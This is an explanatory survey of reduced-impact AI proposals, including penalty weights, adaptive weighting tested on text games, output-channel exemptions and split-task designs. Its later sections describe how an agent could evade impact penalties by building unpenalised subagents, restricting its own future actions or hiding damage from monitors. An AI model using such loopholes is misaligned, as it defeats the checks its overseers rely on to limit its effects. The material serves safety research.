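The low-impact score adapts the attainable-utility penalty for an AI that sees only part of its world. The AI predicts the next state if it takes an action and if it does nothing, then compares the auxiliary rewards it expects in each case. The penalty is the average difference, which lies between 0 and 1. One auxiliary reward might be for people still being able to switch the AI off, and another for the AI's values staying unchanged.

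The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with gaps between the weights that are large enough to enforce the ranking. For low impact and the task, Nayebi requires

α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅

Here α₄ is the weight on low impact and α₅ is the weight on the task. The task reward lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest penalty above zero. Two actions can differ by at most 2B in task reward, so a gain in task reward can never outweigh even the smallest penalty.

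In the formula u − μR, μ is the ratio α₄/α₅. Because the paperclip reward runs only from 0 to 1, μ needs to exceed only 1/c, not 2B/c. With c = 0.02, μ must be more than 50, just above the 49.5 at which the AI in the easy case stops making paperclips. A strict ranking always protects against the drastic plan by making the AI give up the whole task to avoid the smallest impact that R can measure.

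The AI can therefore do useful work only if that work has no penalty. Nayebi suggests two changes for cases where c is very small and the weights would have to be enormous. One rounds every penalty up to a multiple of some fixed step, which makes the AI even more cautious about small effects. The other ignores impact below a threshold τ. With τ = 0.02, the AI in the easy case could make its paperclip. In the hard case, τ = 0.6 would remove the useful plan's penalty and leave the drastic plan with a penalty of 0.005, so any μ above 1.98 would work. But τ = 0.605 would remove both plans' penalties, so the designer would have to find a precise value for τ instead of μ.

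### What Nayebi's theorems cover

The first theorem covers a one-round game in which the AI can act, wait for a person's permission or shut itself down, and neither the AI nor the person sees everything. If the five scores are correct, the weights have the required gaps and the AI maximises perfectly, then it always waits for permission, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. The result doesn't depend on how much the person knows or on whether they are perfectly rational.

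A second theorem allows for mistakes. It bounds the probability that the AI acts without permission, lies or has a penalty above zero:

probability of failure ≤ K × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

K gets smaller as the gaps between the weights get larger. The scoring error is the *largest* error in the weighted total across all situations. This is a demanding requirement for a learned score, which may be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare situations.

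Small errors in estimating impact can also make the bound weak. Suppose c is 0.02 and the AI may misjudge its impact by 0.001. Raising α₄ widens the gap but also multiplies the error, so the bound can't fall below 4 × 0.001/0.02, or 20%, by the formulas for K and the error. The AI might fail much less often than that, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

The third theorem covers several rounds and lets the AI create subagents, which Nayebi assumes have the same five scores. It requires each gap in one round to outweigh everything the AI could gain or lose in all later rounds. Under the paper's formulas, this condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. Designers usually set γ close to 1 so that an agent plans ahead. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, the factor that depends on the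 number of rounds is 11,111 after five rounds.

The four safety scores mostly concern the AI's next step, so a designer could use them to filter each action instead of including them in the long-run sum. This might avoid the condition on γ, but the theorem doesn't cover this design, so it would need its own proof.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an AI that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, although testers can check a limited number of steps. The paper reports no experiments, and Nayebi doesn't claim to offer a finished method for current language models. The paper's clearest result applies to a single decision by an idealised AI, and it doesn't establish how much useful work has an impact penalty of zero.

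### Adjusting the weight after each failure

Overman and Bayati set μ from experience. At each step, the agent chooses among several actions, including a cautious baseline. Weaker AI systems act as overseers and score every action. R is the total difference between their scores for an action and for the baseline, so it has the same form as the attainable-utility penalty. The agent takes the action with the highest u − μR.

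Someone then observes a loss ℓ between 0, for no harm, and 1, for a complete failure. The new weight is

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where t is the step number, α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and η sets how quickly μ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a complete failure raises μ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe actions cancel one failure, which is how the rule aims for a failure rate of one in twenty.

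The rule works only if enough caution eventually makes the agent safe. A set of decision rules is "eventually safe" if there is some level of μ such that, whenever μ stays at or above that level for a certain number of steps, the average loss over those steps stays below a small limit. Overman and Bayati prove that their agent meets this condition if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the baseline action never causes any loss, and every other action has a penalty above zero. There is then a weight μ̄ above which the agent always takes the baseline action. In the paperclip examples, μ̄ is 49.5 in the easy case and about 1.65 in the hard one.

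Each assumption can fail. The baseline action may be dangerous, as it is for a car on a winding road. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, R is zero and no value of μ will stop the agent. If they give the two nearly the same scores, μ has to be very high. For example, an action that gains 1 point of reward and differs from the baseline by 0.01 needs a μ of 100.

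If μ starts no higher than μ̄ + η, the average loss over the first n steps satisfies

average loss ≤ α + [(μ̄ − μ₀)/η + 1]/n

where μ₀ is the starting weight. The last term shrinks as n grows, so the long-run failure rate is at most α. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen. It can take a while to become useful. With μ̄ = 2, μ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the bound is 26% after 100 steps and about 5.2% after 10,000.

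If the weight starts low, the agent can do harm before it rises far enough. Overman and Bayati describe an agent that prefers a harmful action until μ reaches a certain level. If that level is 1 and μ starts at 0, with the same α and η, the agent fails 11 times before it first behaves safely.

### Results on text games and in a changing world

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often do better by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Each overseer scored one concern, such as honesty or preventing harm.

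The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The researchers played each game ten times for 100 steps at every setting, starting with μ = 0.

| Setting | *Kendrickstone*: violations | *Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon*: violations | *Pendragon*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
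| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, and μ rose higher for stricter targets. The 5% target was slightly too strict to reach in 100 steps, as expected from the formula. The 15% target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but in *Pendragon Rising* even that target reduced reward by about a fifth.

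These games suited the method because another copy of Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations right after each action, and the baseline had no excess violations by definition. Outside a game, people may not know which option is safest, and harm may take months to appear. Overman and Bayati also found that failure rates stayed fairly close to their targets when a coding agent was instructed to misbehave.

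One experiment compared an adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without harming wildlife. Animals were common in summer and scarce in winter. When both agents harmed wildlife on about 22.5% to 23% of steps, the agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward (70 against 62). Its failure rate also varied much less between runs.

Two 70-step journeys show how it did this. In summer, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm than the one with the fixed weight (61 against 88). In winter, it explored more of the grid and did almost three times as much harm (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, because the agent gains reward when the risks are lower. A designer who wants as little impact as possible might prefer the agent that stayed still in winter.

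### Failures that nobody can correct

The update rule lowers μ after every step without a loss, so the agent gets bolder until something goes wrong. Suppose the AI in the hard case starts with μ = 1.7, using α = 0.05 and η = 0.1. It does nothing for ten rounds, which lowers μ to 1.65, and then carries out the drastic plan. If the world could recover, μ would rise to 1.745, and the AI would do nothing for 19 rounds before carrying out the drastic plan again. The long-run failure rate would be exactly the 5% the designer asked for, but the AI would never make a paperclip in the intended way.

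The easy case also goes wrong. The AI makes paperclips safely for 338 rounds while μ falls from 1.7 to 0.01, below the safe range. It then carries out the drastic plan and repeats it every twentieth round. A fixed weight of 1 would have avoided all of these failures. The designer could stop μ from falling below 1, but would have to know in advance that 1 was safe, and the update rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

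A limit on the average failure rate is useful for mistakes that people can correct, such as a badly worded e-mail. But reduced impact is a precaution against mistakes that people may never be able to correct, and a limit on the average can't prevent the first of these. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions with a 5% failure rate, and one failure in a thousand is irreversible. The AI would fail about 500 times, and the chance of at least one irreversible failure would be about 39%. Lowering the failure rate to 0.1% would reduce this chance to about 1%, but the designer would also have to start with a high μ to avoid a run of early failures.

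The loss can't exceed 1, so if breaking a vase already has a loss of 1, killing everyone can't have a higher one. The designer could give breaking the vase a much smaller loss, but the rule would still respond to the catastrophe only after it had happened.

The rule also controls only failures that people notice. If they miss half at random, a 5% rate of observed failures means a true rate of about 10%. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed loss matter less over time, and that a limited delay has only a temporary effect, but a consistent error doesn't average out. An AI that was good at hiding damage would therefore make μ fall when it should rise.

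Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend using it alongside separate monitoring of individual actions. The method could still help a designer who had already blocked irreversible actions by other means and wanted to reduce ordinary mistakes. If the penalty is the only safeguard against irreversible failures, the designer has to set μ correctly before the first one occurs, which requires a reliable lower limit on the R of every catastrophic plan.

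## Getting useful work from a reduced-impact AI

If an AI tells people how to deflect an asteroid and they succeed, the world is very different from one without the AI. Any sensible impact measure would give this a high penalty. Even the news that an AI did a small job may have wide effects, so lowering μ may never lead to a safe setting. Because designers usually know what good effect they want, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that they could exempt that effect and keep the penalty on everything else.

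Some jobs have so little effect that the AI can do them without an exception. *Reduced impact AI* gives the example of a steady stream of paperclips passing through the AI's room, with nobody keeping careful records. The AI could add a few paperclips, and 50 years later nobody could tell. But people seldom need such work.

### Exempting one message

An output channel is the one route by which an AI may have a large effect. In Armstrong's comet example, it is a wire that carries the coordinates for aiming a laser. If O is the message, the coarse-grained penalty becomes

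R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

As before, X means that the AI starts, and V_w is the list of values of the chosen variables in world w. Both probabilities are now conditional on the message. The same coordinates lead to the comet's destruction whether or not the AI is on, so saving the Earth adds nothing to R. If the AI also built a secret factory, the factory would exist only in the world with the AI, and R would rise.

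The comparison requires the message to be possible without the AI. Armstrong therefore connects the wire to a noisy gas whenever the AI fails to start, so that random fluctuations could produce the right coordinates. For a message of 20 digits the chance is 1 in 10^20, but this doesn't matter because the formula depends only on what happens after the message.

However, anyone who saw perfect coordinates and knew that the start signal had failed would suspect that the AI had started in some other way, perhaps because of a stray cosmic ray. The world that was supposed to have no AI would then probably contain one. Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with noticing this. His solution is to replace O in the second probability with Õ, which means the same message typed only by the gas.

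The penalty doesn't make the message safe. If people ask for a written plan and the plan leads them to build something disastrous, R can be zero. Limiting the message to two numbers helps. But Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the paper, warned that even a correct coordinate could influence the world in a way nobody intended. If a thousand slightly different aims would all destroy the comet, the AI could choose the one that drops debris where it wants. Kosoy thought the task would be safe for an AI that only solved a mathematical model of the laser and the comet, without having to work out the physics itself.

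Armstrong also considered applying a smaller penalty to effects that pass through the channel. This would discourage the AI from choosing a needlessly disruptive message, but also from saving the Earth.

A commenter on his post pointed out that the designers have to choose the range of permitted messages. If the range is too narrow, the AI can't give a useful answer, and if it is too wide, the AI can pursue its own goal through the message. The commenter thought no range would be safe for some requests, such as "Build me an FAI" (friendly AI). Armstrong replied that for the comet it seemed enough to define O as the output of one particular wire, provided people learned nothing useful in any other way.

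### Conditioning on a success that could have happened anyway

Another approach is to make the message unsurprising. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting a chatbot, or a random selection of messages from the internet, in the box with the AI. If the AI doesn't start, the other source answers, so a coherent message is no longer evidence that the AI is on. But the AI can keep its impact low by imitating the chatbot perfectly, in which case it is no more useful than the chatbot.

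They therefore condition on a later success, not on the message. Suppose people want advice about a list of 1,000 stocks. The AI recommends one if it is on, and a random device picks one if it is off. A year later, people make an announcement, A, if the chosen stock has done better than all the others. The penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|

Without the AI, the chance of the announcement is 1 in 1,000. An AI that picks the best stock half the time makes it 500 times as likely, but is not penalised for this increase. It is penalised only if getting rich on its advice looks different from getting rich on a lucky guess. If it sabotaged the other 999 companies, the difference would be obvious. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump" because it aims for a good result that people might have reached anyway and makes that result more likely.

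The method uses an announcement because it is easier to define than success. Telling an AI to bring about the announcement would be dangerous, since the AI could force somebody to make it. Here the announcement identifies the worlds without the AI in which things went well, so there is no AI to fake it.

The success must not be too unlikely without the AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a random text has a 1 in 10^15 chance of containing a cure for cancer, and that there is a 1 in 10^9 chance that somebody has secretly built another superintelligent AI that will supply one. If people announce a cure while the first AI is off, the secret AI is a million times more likely than luck to be the reason. The first AI would then compare its effects with those of a rival that may have taken over the world. The method is therefore better suited to picking from a short list than to inventing something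 new.

The formula also leaves out every world where the announcement never comes. If the AI's stock fails half the time, this penalty doesn't restrain the AI in those cases. A designer could add a second penalty that compares the worlds without an announcement.

### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong wanted a design that didn't need a special exemption. In *High impact from low impact* (2015), he splits the job of aiming a laser at an asteroid between two AIs, which the later paper calls Alice and Bob. Alice has to give the correct x-coordinate and Bob the correct y-coordinate. Each AI starts only if a separate chance event happens, and both events are almost certain to happen.

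Alice's score counts only the worlds in which Bob is off. If Y is the event that Bob starts, she maximises the expected value of u − μR given ¬Y, where

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, ¬Y) − P(V_w | ¬X, ¬Y)|

Bob's score is the mirror image of hers. The table shows the four possible cases.

| Alice | Bob | Coordinates | Asteroid | Where the case counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Both wrong | Hits Earth | Baseline for both |
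| On | Off | Only x correct | Hits Earth | Alice's score |
| Off | On | Only y correct | Hits Earth | Bob's score |
| On | On | Both correct | Destroyed | Neither score |

Alice compares the first two rows. If Bob is off, the laser misses whatever she does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore earns her task reward and changes almost nothing, so she gives it. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason, and the laser destroys the asteroid. This has an enormous impact, but only in the last row, which neither AI counts.

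Alice's impact isn't exactly zero, because a random y-coordinate might be right. If each coordinate has 1,000 possible values, a correct x and a random y have a one in a thousand chance of hitting the asteroid, compared with one in a million if both are random. Alice's R is therefore about 0.001, which is small enough for a suitable μ to allow.

Nobody has to deceive Alice, because she can be almost certain that Bob is on and still give no weight in her decision to the worlds where he is. Similarly, people write wills that cover the case where their spouse dies first, without believing that this will happen. If Alice escaped and took over the world, she would usually do so with Bob off as well, so the penalty would still apply.

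Most tasks don't divide into two useless halves, but a commenter found a way to divide any yes-or-no question. The operators pick a second, unimportant question that is hard for humans but easy for the AIs, and is equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Bob answers the unimportant question. Alice says "yes" if the two questions have different answers and "no" if they have the same answer. Each message looks like a coin toss by itself, but people can combine them to recover the answer they want. The operators could get an answer of any length by repeating this with a new second question each time. The method would also remove the penalty for whatever people did with that answer, so a long answer would be about as risky as one sent through an output channel.

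### When the AIs can see each other

Alice's penalty doesn't cover what happens when Bob is on. In *High impact from low impact continued* (2015), Armstrong calls this a critical flaw. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else, possibly disastrous, if he is on. This wouldn't lower her score, and since Bob is almost certainly on, the robot would almost certainly not give the coordinate.

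Armstrong's tentative fix is to add another term to Alice's score. A hypothetical superintelligent observer examines her output, and she loses points if the observer could work out that it depended on whether Bob was on. A robot that is safe when Bob is off is probably also safe when he is on, provided its program doesn't depend on him in any way. Armstrong thought the idea had potential but still had flaws.

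The design fails more directly if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, because Alice then has to act as if Bob were off while watching him adjust the laser. *The president didn't die* (2015) illustrates the problems this can cause with an AI that behaves well if the US president dies on 1 April, so its designers make it assume that the president has died, whatever it observes. When it sees the president on television, it has to conclude that a conspiracy is hiding the death. The more it investigates and finds nothing, the more powerful it believes the conspiracy to be, until it starts to doubt the laws of physics.

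Dewey suggested letting the AI form accurate beliefs and changing the one fact just before it makes a decision. Suppose that, given the changed fact, the vice president would have started a nuclear war. The AI then walks through a peaceful Paris, observes it accurately, and acts as if the city were a crater. It might see an intact barracks and start digging under the "rubble". Its actions may be unsafe in the real world even if they would be safe in the world it assumes.

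### Extending a safe concept, and the grue problem

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that Alice could instead learn general concepts, such as "don't take over the world", from the worlds in which Bob is off, and build a robot that followed those concepts in every world. The robot could then look at Bob without having to disbelieve what it saw.

The robot would have to avoid learning too much. When Bob is on, giving the correct coordinate affects whether the asteroid hits the Earth, so a robot that generalised low impact in the obvious way would refuse to give it. The designers might solve this by conditioning on an announcement that the asteroid had missed.

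It could also learn the wrong concept, such as "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, start a nuclear war". This rule describes low impact perfectly in every case Alice considers. People would like to exclude it because it looks artificial, but it is surprisingly hard to say what makes a concept artificial.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate this difficulty. *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* (2015) uses a version in which something is grue if it is green at certain times and blue at others, and bleen if it is the reverse. Suppose grue things are green by day and blue by night. Grue then seems more complicated than green, because its definition refers to time. But someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define green as "grue by day and bleen by night", and would find green more complicated for the same reason.

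Armstrong answers that what counts as natural depends on the world. He imagines a planet with several green suns that are always visible and a blue sun that rises and sets. A diamond there looks blue while the blue sun is up and green otherwise, so the planet's people have a good use for a word like grue. On Earth, we can learn an object's colour and the time separately, but we hardly ever learn that an object is currently grue without learning both.

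Armstrong turned this into a calculation. For a condition D, such as its being daytime, and a category Z, let

K = [P(D, Z) × P(not D, not Z)] / [P(D, not Z) × P(not D, Z)]

Suppose all four combinations start with a probability of 0.25, so K is 1. Someone then sees a photograph of the object in a lit basement and becomes 90% sure it is green, but learns nothing about the time. If Z is "green", K becomes (0.45 × 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.45), which is still 1. If Z is "grue", the same photograph changes K to (0.45 × 0.45)/(0.05 × 0.05), or 81. Armstrong calls a category natural if the logarithm of K varies little over the evidence people expect to find.

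*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015) applies this measure to the laser problem by requiring Alice to define her robot's goals using only natural categories. Switching Bob on must not change the probability of any of these categories by more than a factor of 100. An asteroid impact passes this test because Armstrong assumes an unreliable laser that makes an impact only about ten times less likely. "Bob's robot is walking around" fails because it is almost impossible with Bob off and almost certain with Bob on. Alice's robot should therefore carry on as before when it sees Bob's.

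In the discussion of the post, someone objected that a limit of 100 is far too high for an event like nuclear war, because it would let the probability rise from 0.1% to 10%. One suggestion was to lower the limit to 2 and exempt deflecting the asteroid, but the exchange ended with the admission that this might be the "fatal flaw". A powerful AI could also change which categories are natural, for example by smashing clocks and installing bleen detectors everywhere. Armstrong tried to prevent this by calculating K from evidence that the AI can't affect.

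Stuart Armstrong continued to work on the general problem. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he discusses how an AI could sensibly extend a concept such as "hot dog" to a picture of an unfamiliar kind of sausage and bread.

### Pink cars

The methods so far don't specify which consequences of a successful task should be exempt from counting as impact. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink with as little impact as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink, and may enjoy it. An AI that counted this as impact might interfere with their eyesight to prevent it, which would be another case of offsetting.

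If the designers exempted everything that follows from the cars being pink, they might also exempt unwanted effects of the paint itself. The AI could use paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are finished. The designers want to allow people's surprise at the cars but forbid the spread of the machines, and the obvious difference is that people would mind only the spread.

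One way to avoid an appeal to values is for the AI to treat as exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing a task share. Almost every way of painting a car pink leads to somebody noticing, but very few lead to paint that spreads, so only the noticing could be exempt. This needs some method of counting the ways to paint a car. It also gives the wrong answer for some tasks. If people ask an AI to shut down a nuclear plant, they want it to take special care to prevent a leak, even if a typical shutdown releases a little radiation.

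### Whether the line depends on human values

Armstrong (2019) argues in *Reversible changes* that no impact measure can make such distinctions without some information about what people want. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and its fastest route would kick a bucket of water into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, refilling it is difficult. If the water is from the last bath of somebody's late husband, nothing can replace it.

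The robot can't solve this by always avoiding the bucket. Nearly every action does irreversible harm by *some* possible standard, so a robot that avoided all such harm would never move.

A commenter replied that attainable utilities might distinguish some of these cases without information about people. If the salt mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it lowers the score the robot could reach on many goals, so the robot gets a higher penalty for kicking the bucket. This seems right for the industrial water. It doesn't help with the bath water, which is useless for most goals and matters only because of one person's feelings about it.

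*Simplified preferences needed simplified preferences* (2019) makes the same argument with an AI that has four possible outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and its designers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Someone who hated yellow lights enough would consider the war the low-impact choice. A measure that treats every possible goal equally has no grounds for excluding this absurd standard.

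Armstrong still thinks that defining low impact is strictly easier than defining everything people value. People with very different morals can agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases and needn't worry about air currents. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that such formal arguments require near certainty, and that people often solve problems that are impossible to solve in general. An AI that understood the world well might never take hatred of yellow lights seriously. But Shah was more pessimistic about impact measures than about some other safety proposals, because he expected such measures to either miss catastrophes or prevent useful work.

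Krakovna has reached a similar view to Armstrong's. In an interview with AXRP (2021), she said it was "probably not possible" to make an impact measure that was both useful and independent of human values. In her reply to Armstrong's bucket example, she said this dependence on human values was acceptable as long as the measure needed less information about people than a full account of their values would. The remaining question is how a designer can supply enough of that information.

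### Lists, reports and plans that can stop

A short list of permitted effects may be enough for a single task, because the designers would have to think only about that task's good effects. For a cancer cure, the list might include people feeling healthier, living longer and using more resources, and the AI would be penalized for any other effect. But an AI that works on many tasks could gain by persuading its programmers to add items to the list, or by looking for harmful effects that they would approve by mistake.

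The AI could instead report large effects to its operators before acting, as Arbital suggests. For the pink cars, the report might list that owners will notice, that paint will be scarce for a month, and that the paint will copy itself. An operator who had never thought about self-copying paint could still reject the plan after reading this. Operators would judge the effects when they review each plan, so nobody would have to write those value judgements into the AI's design. The list has to be complete and short enough to read.

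The operators also have to understand the report. In *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, Yudkowsky prefers plans that can be described briefly in the operators' concepts, so that people can inspect and understand the AI's reasoning. The alternative is a plan no human could follow, with a message the AI has chosen for its effect on the operators' minds, which could be another uncontrolled output channel. Wilbin's interview with the AI researcher Max Harms covers a related proposal, in which an AI's only goal is to be corrigible. It would obey people in careful, low-impact ways and tell them without prompting when something might be going wrong.

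A third precaution is to choose plans that people can abort midway. The AI prepares a way to stop at every stage, so that the steps already taken and the stopping procedure together have little impact. If it needed self-copying machines to paint the cars, it would give each one a self-destruct switch. This protects people from effects that the report missed, if they notice in time and the switch still works. It is less useful for operations that are dangerous to leave half finished, or for things people can't take back, such as published information.

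### What this means for bootstrapping

In bootstrapping, the AI's safety research is supposed to have a large effect, and that effect is also where most of the danger lies.

If the output channel is exempt from the penalty, the penalty could still stop the AI from acquiring computers or contacting outsiders while it worked, but it would not apply to a subtle error in the research. A design for a trustworthy AI is far longer than a pair of coordinates, so it leaves more room for such an error. Dividing the work between several AIs might not help. The commenter who objected to "Build me an FAI" thought the AIs could coordinate their answers.

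Conditioning on success would suit a narrower job, such as choosing which of 1,000 research proposals to fund. A random choice could have picked the best one, so the comparison world would be fairly ordinary. But somebody has to announce that the research succeeded, and flaws in safety research may take much longer to appear than the year it takes for stock prices to become public.

If the first AI succeeds, people may also run more AIs, which would be a large effect of the first one. Asked about this, Armstrong replied that people must learn of the first AI's success only through the output channel. The penalty then exempts this effect, so it gives the first AI no reason to prevent people from running another AI or to care whether that AI is safe.

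The research questions best suited to a reduced-impact AI have short answers that people can check without trusting the AI. A formal proof that a small program can verify is a good example, as long as people have stated the theorem correctly. The operators would have to review a broad theory of how to align AI as carefully as if the AI that produced it had no impact penalty.

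## How a capable agent can score low and still change the world

An impact penalty gives an AI a reason to avoid large effects that R counts, but also to look for large effects that R misses. Suppose the best honest plan for making a paperclip scores 0.6 after the penalty, and a plan that uses a gap in the measure scores 0.99. A maximiser will choose the second plan, even without a separate motive to cheat. A stricter penalty can make evasion more rewarding. If μ is so high that the AI would otherwise do nothing and score 0, using the gap raises its score by 0.99 instead of 0.39.

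A more capable AI also considers more plans. If one plan in a million exploits a gap, an AI that tries a thousand plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an AI that tries ten million is almost certain to find one. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI may think of a loophole its designers missed, and expect more analysis to lower the risk. *Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes a stricter standard, that a measure for an advanced agent must leave "no clever strategy" for evading it.

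### Why it is hard to forbid helpers

A subagent is an agent that another agent builds or directs. *The subagent problem is really hard* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how subagents defeat many kinds of limit. An AI with a limited number of computing steps can use them to write a second AI that has no such limit. An oracle can stay in its box while arranging for a copy of itself to run outside it. An AI may even let people switch it off, because its subagents will finish its task.

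The obvious remedy is to forbid subagents, but nobody has a good definition of one. A subagent might be a company, an employee the AI has persuaded to help, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers. Armstrong's best attempt was to look for things that react and plan. For example, a meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large effect, but a planning agent would probably divert it. An AI that knew about this test could evade it by building a helper that ignored meteors.

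In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong tried to measure how much information a helper processes. In his example, the helper is a robot that has to fetch a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the rest. Someone will announce the right door after the robot's builder is asleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that understands the announcement always succeeds. Armstrong suggested adding guards and other obstacles to make the scale finer, but he expected the idea to fail "without something more".

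He hoped that reduced impact could limit subagents without defining them. This is plausible for a measure that compares the world with the AI on and off. If a helper builds a secret factory, the factory exists only in the world where the AI is on, so it raises R just as if the AI had built it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is more vulnerable because it measures what the agent itself could achieve.

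### A helper that AUP doesn't penalise

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) gives the example of a robot that earns its task reward by reaching a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that enters one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button, which the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's attainable utility therefore depends on its distance from a teleporter, which is two moves at the start. If μ is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. It reaches the blue button without becoming powerful, as the designers intended.

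Now suppose there are spare parts beside the robot. It can build a helper without moving nearer to a teleporter or further away, so building has no penalty. The robot then does nothing for ever. Under the stepwise baseline, AUP compares each action with the null action, and here they are the same:

|Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, ∅)| = 0

Meanwhile the helper teleports to the blue button, carrying the robot if the robot itself has to be there. In Armstrong's example, building the helper is worthwhile if it takes at least three fewer turns than walking.

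Armstrong points out that the helper can maximise the same task reward minus the same penalty, as long as the penalty still refers to the *first* robot's abilities.

He also found a general version of the trick. The robot programs its helper to dismantle itself if the robot starts pursuing an auxiliary reward. AUP calculates attainable utility by assuming that the robot does pursue that reward, so the calculation describes a future with no helper. For the workshop robot in the earlier example, the attainable scores stay at 6 for flowers and 4 for painting, and R is zero. The robot never pursues flowers or painting, so the helper is never dismantled and can take the master key.

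This proof assumes that the robot can build the helper in one step. In practice, building takes time and materials, and each step might change the robot's attainable utilities. Armstrong has no proof that an AI could always avoid these changes. He argues that a superintelligent system would usually find a way, since he found several himself, and that the helper only has to make the penalty lower than it would be under other plans. His examples show that AUP has no general protection against subagents, but not how often an agent could exploit this.

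### Changing the baseline

Inaction rollouts don't reliably close the gap. If the forecast policy differs from the one the robot will actually follow, the helper can behave well as long as the robot follows the forecast policy, and do as it likes once the robot departs from it.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) also tests the baseline in which the robot has never acted. The robot starts eight steps from a red button, and the penalty applies to any increase in its ability to reach that button. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A short route to the blue button passes beside the red one, where the robot's attainable utility would rise to 0.9. If a helper takes this route while the robot stays still, the robot's attainable utility remains 0.43.

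The helper must not be under the robot's control. If the robot could shout "go south" and have the helper press the red button, the calculation would include that possibility and the penalty would rise. The helper also can't press the red button on its way, because the robot could then earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The helper can therefore gain the power to change the auxiliary rewards, as long as it doesn't actually change them.

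Penalties on losses are harder to evade. Suppose the robot has to give its own legs to the helper. The robot can then no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on losses applies unless the helper stays near enough to press the button on the robot's orders. In Naiff and Goel's summary, subagents can get round a penalty on gaining abilities but not one on losing them. Relative reachability in its original form is therefore less vulnerable to subagents than AUP. But AUP's designers counted gains to stop an agent from disabling its off switch, and a subagent can evade that part of the penalty.

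The underlying problem can arise without a subagent. A robot could lock its own steering so that it can only walk straight ahead. It could then pass the red button without a penalty, because it couldn't turn towards the button. If R is based on what an agent *could* do later, the agent can lower R by restricting its own future actions.

One commenter considered removing the comparison with the null action, so that the penalty would apply to the level of attainable utility itself. The agent would then have a reason to stop people around it from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents.

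### Turner's reply

Turner agreed that Armstrong had found an important problem. In a comment on the teleporter example, he wrote that an agent could make the formal measure of its power no longer reflect its actual power, and he called this the main open challenge for impact measures.

He then proposed replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward. An agent seeks power to do better at its own task, he argued, so the penalty should apply when it becomes more able to do that task. It could hardly hide this from a measure of the same ability. The new penalty was

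R(s, a) = max( V(a) − V(∅), 0 ) / ( V* − Q(s, ∅) )

V(a) is the best task score the agent could expect from the next step onwards after taking action a, and V(∅) is the equivalent score after waiting. V* is the best score it could expect from its present position, so the denominator is what it would lose by waiting one step. If it would lose nothing, it waits. The formula excludes any reward the agent collects immediately and penalises only gains.

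In the grid world with an off switch, this agent left the switch alone when μ was above 0.125, while an earlier version of AUP needed μ above 1. But Armstrong relayed another loophole, which a commenter called Ofer had noticed first. The agent arranges that if it finishes its helper on time, the helper holds the agent back for one turn before starting work. If the agent pauses for a turn, the helper starts work as soon as it is finished. The job begins on the same turn either way, so the agent can attain the same task score whether it builds the helper or waits, and R is zero. Once the helper exists, the agent can stay idle forever.

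*Towards a New Impact Measure* proved that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve some other goal. The theorem doesn't help here, because the agent's measured ability never changes.

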